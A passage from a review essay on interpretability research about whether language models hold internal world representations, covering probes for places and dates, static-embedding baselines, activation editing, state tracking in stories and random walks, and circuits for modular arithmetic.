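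*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the representation is good. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network received only code numbers for the cities, but its activations came to form a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, along with some of the old data. If the network had added the new cities to its map, it should have been able to answer the other kinds of question about them too. It often could after fine-tuning on angles, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

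Passing the test of Vafa and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a network represents the state in a usable form. A network that fails could lack the representation, or fine-tuning could have failed to use it. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their short-context networks on forces, so it is unknown whether the forces their probes found would help with a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, putting the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun, gave the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, but they either failed to recognise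 that it applied or failed to carry out the calculation. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

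## Places and dates in large language models

The networks trained on Othello, taxi rides and orbits each had one small world to learn. A large language model's training text describes an open-ended world, but some facts about that world have known values, such as the coordinates of cities and the death dates of historical figures. Researchers can check whether a model's activations contain these values.

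### Reading a map out of Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the first large test of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, mainly on Meta's Llama-2 language models. They collected six lists of names, ran each name through the model, and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. They then trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date from these recordings. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the probe less likely to fit noise. The table gives the R² on names not used to train the probe.

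| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

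Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones. Asking for the place's location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

A probe can produce a map of the world even if the network does not represent where countries are. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn from its training labels to match the direction for France with a latitude of 46 degrees north and the direction for Japan with 36. Its predictions would look like a map, but the coordinates would have come from the labels.

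To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out every place in one country, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, close to random guessing. Leaving out the historical figures from one century hardly changed the error.

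When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They conceded that features for larger regions could produce the same result, since a probe trained without French towns can still use whatever marks a French town as European.

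They also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions and whose activity tracked location or date across different kinds of names. They fixed a "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at a range of values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three examples. When they switched off a "space neuron", some of the largest increases in loss came where the text named a continent, as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For time neurons, the largest increases were mostly in predicting song and album titles. They listed only the ten worst cases for each neuron, so these results give little idea of how much the model depends on it.

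Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", but did not claim to have found rules for how anything changes. In Andreas's terms, the question here is only whether the models have a map.

### Word counts that contain geography

Static word embeddings are much simpler than a language model. They give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, so "London" has the same vector whether the sentence is about England or Ontario. Researchers represent a longer name by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order, and no network processes the name. If these vectors predict a city's coordinates as well as a language model's activations do, then predicting coordinates from the activations is not evidence that the model has anything beyond surface statistics.

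Researchers knew long before Llama-2 that word counts carry information about where places are. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) recounts that in 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word co-occurrence. Louwerse later did something similar for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2015 and 2017, other researchers predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from static word embeddings. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better at this than Word2Vec, a static embedding.

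Gurnee and Tegmark cited most of this work, but noted that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test static embeddings on their much larger lists.

### The same test without a language model

Barenholtz ran that test on the places and the historical figures, with the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. Probes on averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

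Word counts therefore account for a good part of the original result. Llama-2 also starts with a fixed vector for each token, and averaging these vectors over the tokens in a name gave about the same accuracy as the static embeddings. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy comes from how its layers process the name.

The layers can, for example, work out which place or person a name refers to. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, an embedding that gives each Wikipedia article a vector. The vector reflects the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. London in Ontario therefore has a different vector from London in England, though neither vector changes with context. For the places and people that have an article vector, the table compares these vectors with fastText, a static word embedding, and with two language models. Pythia-2.8B is smaller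 than Llama-2-7B and was trained on far less text. Where a cell has two figures, they are for latitude and longitude.

| | fastText, averaged | Article vectors | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, R² | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Median error | 3,038 km | 2,448 km | 1,192 km | 758 km |
| Correlation within countries | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.24 |
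| Year of death, R² | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Median error | 160 years | 109 years | 124 years | 84 years |
| Correlation within centuries | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The article vectors do about as well as Llama-2 on year of death. Barenholtz describes them as matching Pythia on coordinates, which is true of R² but not of the typical error. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent affect it a lot. The median error, which describes an ordinary place, is half as large for Pythia as for the article vectors, and less than a third as large for Llama-2.

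Barenholtz grants that the article vectors have an important advantage in the comparison, because they specify which London is meant, while a language model has to infer it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can contain this much geographical information, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

He also looked for words that a probe might rely on. Names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred". Names of places further west tend to be closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities, and those further south to "mozambican" and "dengue". Closeness to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words is itself a coordinate.

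### A blurred map or a list of countries

Barenholtz mainly argues that a high R² may show only that a language model sorts names into the right country or century. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries, so guessing each place's position as the average of the other places in its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any of the language models. Guessing each person's date of death from the century alone would give an R² of almost exactly 1.

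A map or timeline should also order items within those groups. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each group's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlating what remained. The correlations in the table are low for every representation. He concludes that Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, as one would expect from richer word associations.

For dates, this conclusion does not follow, because an inaccurate timeline would also do badly within centuries. The death years in this comparison have a standard deviation of 482 years. An R² of 0.82 is what a correct timeline would score if random errors of about 226 years blurred it. Death years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of only about 29 years, so the blurred timeline's correlation within centuries would be about

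29 / √(29² + 226²) ≈ 0.13

Llama-2's value was 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.08 for fastText, 0.12 for the article vectors and 0.10 for Pythia, all close to the measured values. The test can't distinguish a blurred timeline from a list of centuries.

It is more informative for places. An evenly blurred map with Llama-2's accuracy would give correlations of nearly 0.5 within countries, but the measured correlations were 0.36 and 0.24. So the probe seems to depend partly on which country a place is in.

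But the activations contain more information about location within countries than that probe used. Fitting differences within countries does little to reduce a probe's total error, because they account for so little of it. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 represents a fair amount about where places lie inside a country, and most of it is missing from those embeddings. This is the best evidence in the study that the model represents something finer than a list of countries. Better word associations could perhaps produce the same result, though, since texts about two towns on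 the same coast share more vocabulary than texts about a coastal town and a mountain village.

In Barenholtz's harshest test, which left out one continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were missing, the median error in longitude was more than 140 degrees for the word embeddings and both language models. The language models did better when the test left out a long period of history. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static embeddings all scored below zero.

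The failure on continents shows how much the probe's accuracy depends on having neighbouring places in its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model has no map. When the Americas are left out of training, the probe has to predict longitudes almost entirely outside its training range, and a straight-line fit can be very inaccurate there even if the activations are in good geographical order.

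Llama-2's coordinates could therefore reflect either a rough map or detailed associations that sort places by region. Reading coordinates out of a model does not show that it has a map, because static embeddings also yield coordinates to a considerable degree. Nor is it enough for a model to outperform static embeddings, since it could do that by recognising more names and assigning them to the right country. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a world model. The largest model he probed was Llama-2-7B, and current models may do better on the held-out continents.

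### Why nearby places get similar vectors

A mathematical account of these results came from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. It starts from a measure of how strongly two words attract each other in text:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log [ P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) ]

Here P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and P(*i*) P(*j*) is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. If "January" and "February" appear together twice as often as they would if independent, their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Word2Vec and similar methods learn vectors whose dot products approximate the PMI of every pair of words.

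Karkada and colleagues found that for months, years and American states, the attraction between two words depends mostly on the distance between them in time or space. They proved that the vectors must then take a particular shape. If *x* runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for the month at *x* is proportional to

(*a*₁ cos π*x*, *a*₁ sin π*x*, *a*₂ cos 2π*x*, *a*₂ sin 2π*x*, …)

The first two numbers put the months in order around a circle. The later ones add faster waves, which appear as ripples on the circle because *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on get smaller. Historical years do not repeat, so they form an open, rippled curve. States form a bent sheet on which neighbouring states are close together. The predicted shapes matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

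The theory also explains why linear probes work so well. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does, so a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from the waves. More waves give finer resolution. The theory may also explain the failure on held-out continents, because a sum of waves fitted to one part of a curve can be very inaccurate on the rest.

The circle of months remained even after every co-occurrence between two months was removed from the Wikipedia counts, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern, so the months' positions can be recovered from how often they appear with the rest of the vocabulary.

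This weakens the contrast between surface statistics and a map. The counts have this shape because people write about places near each other in the same articles, and about skiing in winter. These word statistics contain a rough map, much as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out. Finding the same map in a language model is therefore unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about what else the model has learned.

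The theory covers only fixed vectors, but language models adjust their vectors to the context. Karkada and colleagues give the example of "May", which is also a verb. When the prompt made clear that the word meant the month, the model's representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

Language models can also learn a map that they could not have derived from which place names appear together. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented 1,024 places on a grid 100 kilometres wide. They further trained a small language model on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of these places. The pairs were not chosen for being close, so the model could not infer locations from which names appeared together. After training on 80 per cent of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the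 others with an average error of 0.11 per cent. A nonlinear probe located places it had not been trained on to within 1.2 kilometres on average, compared with 39 kilometres before the model was trained on the sentences. This shows what a language model can learn from text, but not what Llama-2 learned, because ordinary text seldom gives locations so precisely.

### Editing places and dates

None of these comparisons shows whether a language model uses the locations and dates in its activations. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this in GPT-Neo, a next-token predictor with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". They changed the activations at the city's name, halfway through the network, in small steps that moved a nonlinear probe's reading towards or away from the true location.

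Moving the reading closer to the truth raised the model's accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it away reduced accuracy to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near the limit of what it could do, so better coordinates hardly helped. They may be right, but the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses a map. That edit took eighty steps away from the truth with no particular destination, and it may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range, which could ruin the prediction for many reasons.

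In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's location reading to Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as one would expect if location mattered, but the change was too small to alter the answer. The scores came from a separate classifier trained on the last layer, so they were not the model's own predictions.

Edits to dates have worked better than edits to places. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and it correctly answered 1902. As they pushed the activations further along a direction associated with birth year, the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. The correlation between the strength of the edit and the model's answer was 0.84 for the birth years of 100 people and 0.55 for the longitude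 of places.

The edits also changed answers they were not aimed at. Birth-year edits shifted the stated year of death with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But across all the combinations tested, the correlation averaged 0.58 for unrelated properties and 0.85 for the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the directions stand for larger or smaller numbers in general. An edit meant to increase the population of Zittau, a German town, changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

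In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) later fitted a curve like those Karkada and colleagues describe to Llama-2-7B's activations for the release dates of songs, films and books. Adding the point on the curve for a chosen year to the activations made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. The edit worked best in the eighth to fifteenth layers and had no effect from the twentieth onwards, presumably because the model had already used the date by then. In most cases the model still answered with a sensible year, so the edit had not simply broken it. The edit's success varied a good deal with the chosen year.

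Modell also found a curved sheet for places in the United States. After a rotation that makes such patterns as compact as possible, many of them picked out a single state. This fits Barenholtz's view that regions account for much of the structure, although a rotation chosen for compactness tends to produce regions. Modell did not edit the activations for places.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight-line edits to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations along a curve fitted through the days made the answer pass through each day in turn, whereas moving them in a straight line between the same two points made it jump between days that are not neighbours. In some tests, straight-line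 edits also gave unrelated words more probability than any one of the possible answers. The order of the days in the activations therefore affects the output, but these edits were at layer 28 of 32, where a model is already preparing its answer, and they concerned the calendar and people's ages, not history or geography.

The causal evidence is therefore fairly good for dates and thin for places. The experiments also checked only one answer at a time, so they did not test whether an edit changes related answers consistently. If a model relied on a map, an edit that moved Tokyo to South America should also change the model's answers about the city's time zone, its neighbouring cities and its distance from Lima, and those answers should agree with one another. Such consistency should not be assumed, because Andreas describes an edit that changed Sundar Pichai's employer but left Google with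 its old chief executive.

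## Situations described in a prompt: tracking what is where as a text unfolds

Llama-2 could learn where Paris is from the many sentences about Paris in its training data. But if a prompt tells a new story in which someone hides a key in a box, the training data can't contain the key's location. The model has to get the location from the story, and it may change with every sentence.

In the story "Ann puts the key in the red box. Ben puts the key in the blue box," the key ends up in the blue box. If the sentences change places, it ends up in the red one, so a reader has to treat each sentence as an update to the situation. Knowing which words go together does not help, because both versions contain the same words. An average of static word vectors, which predicts the coordinates of real places fairly well, would be identical for the two stories.

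*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into classes by how hard they are to follow. In the easiest class, each fact is written once and never changes, so a model only has to find it again. The seating puzzles that Vafa and colleagues used are similar, since the people never move. In the next class, a new value replaces the old one regardless of what it was, as when Ben puts the key in the blue box. In the hardest classes, the effect of an update can depend on the current state. For example, "Swap the contents of the two boxes" moves the key to the blue box only if it was in the red one.

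### Beakers and adventure games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of such situations in the language models BART and T5 in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Neither model is strictly a next-token predictor, because both first learned to restore damaged text. The researchers then trained them to continue two kinds of text. One lists the contents of some beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other records a text adventure game in which a player opens doors and picks up objects. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is empty, though the text never says so.

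Linear probes predicted the final state of each beaker or object from the model's vectors for the words that mention it. The table gives the percentage correct for T5 and for three baselines.

| | Single beakers | All beakers in a text | Single game objects | Whole game state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
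| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5 beats every baseline, but its representation of the beakers is incomplete. Most of what the probes found came from training on ordinary text. T5 scored 94.3 per cent on single game objects without any training on adventure games, while a model trained only on the games scored 81.2 per cent.

The researchers also edited the vectors. They took two texts with the same starting beakers, the first ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the second with one to drain the second beaker. They then copied the vectors for the second beaker from the second text into the first. This combination, which no real text had produced, should represent two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the unedited texts.

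This shows that the models use what these vectors contain, but the copied vectors may have contained little more than "someone drained this beaker". When a listener raised a similar point at Andreas's 2024 lecture, Andreas agreed that the models probably store the most recent text about each object, along with its implications. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested for the state using a model's predictions instead of a probe, and reported results contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas. It also found that adding explicit descriptions of the state to the training text improved a model's predictions, which suggests that the model had not learned to track the state fully from ordinary training.

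### Swapping the meanings of instructions

A probe may do some of the tracking itself, as Mitchell objected about Othello-GPT. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model on texts that each gave examples of a program's inputs and outputs, followed by the program. They then trained probes to read the states a program passes through as it runs from the model's activations.

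The control swaps the meanings of the instructions and trains a new probe to predict the resulting states. Suppose the programs steer a robot, and "move" and "pick up" exchange meanings. The text of each program stays the same, so a probe that computes the states from the text should predict the new ones about as accurately as the old. But a model that has tracked the robot under the real meanings is unlikely to record where it would be under the false ones. A drop in accuracy after the swap is therefore evidence that the tracking happened in the model rather than in the probe.

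Jin and Rinard conclude that the model learned what programs do. In the second half of training, its ability to write correct programs for new specifications rose together with the probes' accuracy. This is only a correlation, since training could improve both separately. The activations also contained information about states that the program would reach in lines the model had not yet written.

This experiment counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to do so, since nobody told this model what the examples were for. It doesn't directly contradict their argument about Java code, because they excluded inputs and outputs, which this model's training text contained.

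### Following a shuffle

A probe can find a state without revealing how the model computed it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the computation using shuffles, where each update acts on the result of the previous ones. They trained small language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Here is a short example with three objects, starting from ABC:

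1. Swap the first two: BAC.
2. Swap the last two: BCA.
3. Swap the first two: CBA.
4. Move the first to the end: BAC.

Some models seemed to use what the researchers call an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring shuffles before applying them. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 swap the last two objects. Applying these two combined shuffles to ABC gives BCA and then BAC, the same result as before. Each round of combining doubles the number of steps each combined shuffle covers, so 100 shuffles need only seven rounds. The researchers found no evidence that the models went through the steps in turn, as a person probably would.

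Other models seemed to begin with a shortcut, checking whether the steps add up to an odd or an even number of swaps. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are one swap each and step 4 amounts to two, for a total of five. An odd number of swaps can turn ABC only into BAC, ACB or CBA, which rules out half of the six possible orders. The count does not depend on the order of the steps, so a network can finish it within a few layers. These models then chose among the remaining orders using a version of the associative algorithm.

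To trace the computation, the researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for the first few positions. If this brought back the original answer, later positions still depended on information stored in the restored ones. The number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the model used the associative algorithm. With step-by-step tracking, it would have grown by one position per layer. Probes also found the correct order for exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. The researchers caution that these patterns are necessary for the algorithms but do not prove that a model uses them.

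Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut generally did better on sequences longer than those in training, though models with it could still tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

Othello-GPT also has too few layers to update its board move by move, so transformers might generally solve such tasks by combining moves in parallel. With five objects, the shuffling task is hard enough that many other tracking problems can be converted into it. But during training, the researchers gave the shuffling models the correct order of the objects after every shuffle, whereas ordinary text rarely states the full situation even once. They leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow a story.

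### What a character believes

A next-token predictor's activations at each word depend only on the text up to that point, so it can't revise its vector for an early word after processing later ones, as BART and T5 can. It has to store facts where they occur and retrieve them when they become relevant.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Carla did not see Bob fill the bottle, the right answer to what she believes the bottle holds is "unknown".

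The model appears to label each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the corresponding character and container. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last position of the prompt, and attention finds the drink with matching labels. The result is "the second drink", which the model uses in another lookup to retrieve the word "coffee".

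The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. In the original story, the correct answer was the second drink, coffee. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so the answer to the same question was its first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the story about tea into the original. Copying after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer for both. The copied activations evidently represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

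If the text says that Carla can see what Bob does, a further lookup adds Bob's information to hers. Copying the activations for such a sentence into a story where Carla could not see Bob changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

Prakash and colleagues see this as a systematic solution rather than superficial association, and the switch to "beer" supports that reading. But nothing in these stories changes after it is first stated, so the model only has to find a fact again, which is the easiest kind of tracking. The model also seems to work out a character's belief only when asked about it, so a probe for that belief earlier in the text might find nothing, even if the model later answers correctly.

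### A map made from a random walk

Conversely, a probe can find a state that the model fails to use. The clearest examples come from a task from Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025), who placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words along a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, without mentioning a grid, and Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word.

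As the walk grew longer, the model's vectors for the words shifted into the shape of the grid. The researchers measured this by the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, which reached their minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. When they put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual calendar order still dominated the vectors, but the new ring appeared in other directions.

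A map like this could be a by-product of attention, which mixes information from recent words into each word's vector. In a random walk, the recent words are mostly neighbours, so neighbours' vectors might become similar whether or not the model later needs a map.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use the map. They gave four open-weight models the same walks in two formats. When the models had to continue the walk immediately, they reliably chose a neighbour. When a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, they often failed, even though the map was just as clear in their activations.

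In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 per cent right. That may overstate how much they used the map. Only eight pairs on this grid fit the rule, and the prompt showed six. No word occurs in two pairs, so the six pairs and the new word rule out 13 of the 16 words, and a guess among the other three is right a third of the time.

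The rule itself was not the main difficulty, since some models scored above 75 per cent when Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, did better than the open-weight models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

A state can therefore be decodable and yet idle, and it can be idle for one task while the model uses it for another.

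### Worked examples and the idle map

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples can get a model to use the map. Their prompts used fruit names, walks of 48 to 80 steps and the rule of moving two squares. Before the question, they added up to 32 solved problems of the same kind. Each had its own walk and put the fruit in different places, so the model could not copy an answer.

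Adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy in all nine models tested, which came from seven model families. GPT-6.1 Terra, answering without written reasoning, exceeded 80 per cent with 32 examples. The examples did not make the map clearer. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a probe scored 0.78 at telling neighbours from other pairs without examples and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is chance. But the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded the map, which may have made it easier for later layers to use.

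To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased the directions that encoded it and, for comparison, the same number of random directions. The table shows how much each edit lowered the log-probability of the right answer for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid.

| Worked examples | Map erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Erasing the map did less harm than erasing random directions when the prompt had no worked examples, but twice as much when it had 16. This relative harm increased with examples in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five layouts, significantly in 12 of them. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that worked examples make models rely more on the map.

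The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. In the table, erasing the map did slightly less harm with examples than without. Its harm grew relative to that of the random edit only because the random edit became much less harmful. Across all 15 combinations, examples made the random edit less harmful every time, but they made erasing the map more harmful in only eight. The effect is also small, since a drop of 0.106 in log-probability cuts the probability by about a tenth. However, new probes could still partly recover the map after the erasure, so the experiment may understate how much the models use it.

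Matsutani and colleagues also say that much of the improvement came from ruling out words already used in the pairs. When they shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, but larger closed models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, did clearly worse. The behavioural evidence that models use the layout is therefore strongest for models whose activations the researchers could not examine. A more direct test would be to take an open model that fails when the walk is shuffled, move one word on its internal map, and see whether the answer changes to match.

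## Arithmetic: one algorithm or many partial rules

Unlike the shuffling task, which researchers had to invent, sums are common in ordinary text. Addition is also a clear test of whether a model has learned a general method. There are about 10²⁰ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so no model can have memorised all the answers. The method taught in schools needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Wrong answers can also indicate which method was used. Someone who forgets to carry will get 72 for 47 + 35, while someone who is estimating might get 80 or 83.

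### Adding angles

The clearest case of a network that learned an algorithm is a very small transformer with one layer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the next token. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems.

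A clock face shows the method it learned. Clocks add modulo 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. If each hour is 30 degrees, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*
sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 8 + 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, helps to separate them:

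| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30-degree circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150-degree circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would lead by only about 0.0015. The network used five circles.

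The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Removing any of the five circles from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

The network memorised its training problems before it learned this method. It soon got all of them right but still failed on new problems, and its accuracy on those reached nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new problems jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the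 memorised answers. Without this penalty or a similar one, their networks did not grok.

Different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. Multiplication modulo a prime long looked messier, because analyses found a jumble of frequencies in the networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order, much as the first Othello probes sorted discs by the wrong categories. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals that the network is again adding on circles.

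These networks were trained only on the same few thousand problems, repeated thousands of times, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from scattered examples, along with everything else in its training data.

### Rules that vote on the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four pretrained language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations and numbers up to 300. Every answer was a single token, so the models could not write out intermediate steps.

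To find which components matter, the researchers ran a model on one problem and replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They measured how far the prediction moved from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. From the sixteenth layer on, blocks of neurons at the last position produce the answer. With all other components held at their average activity, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

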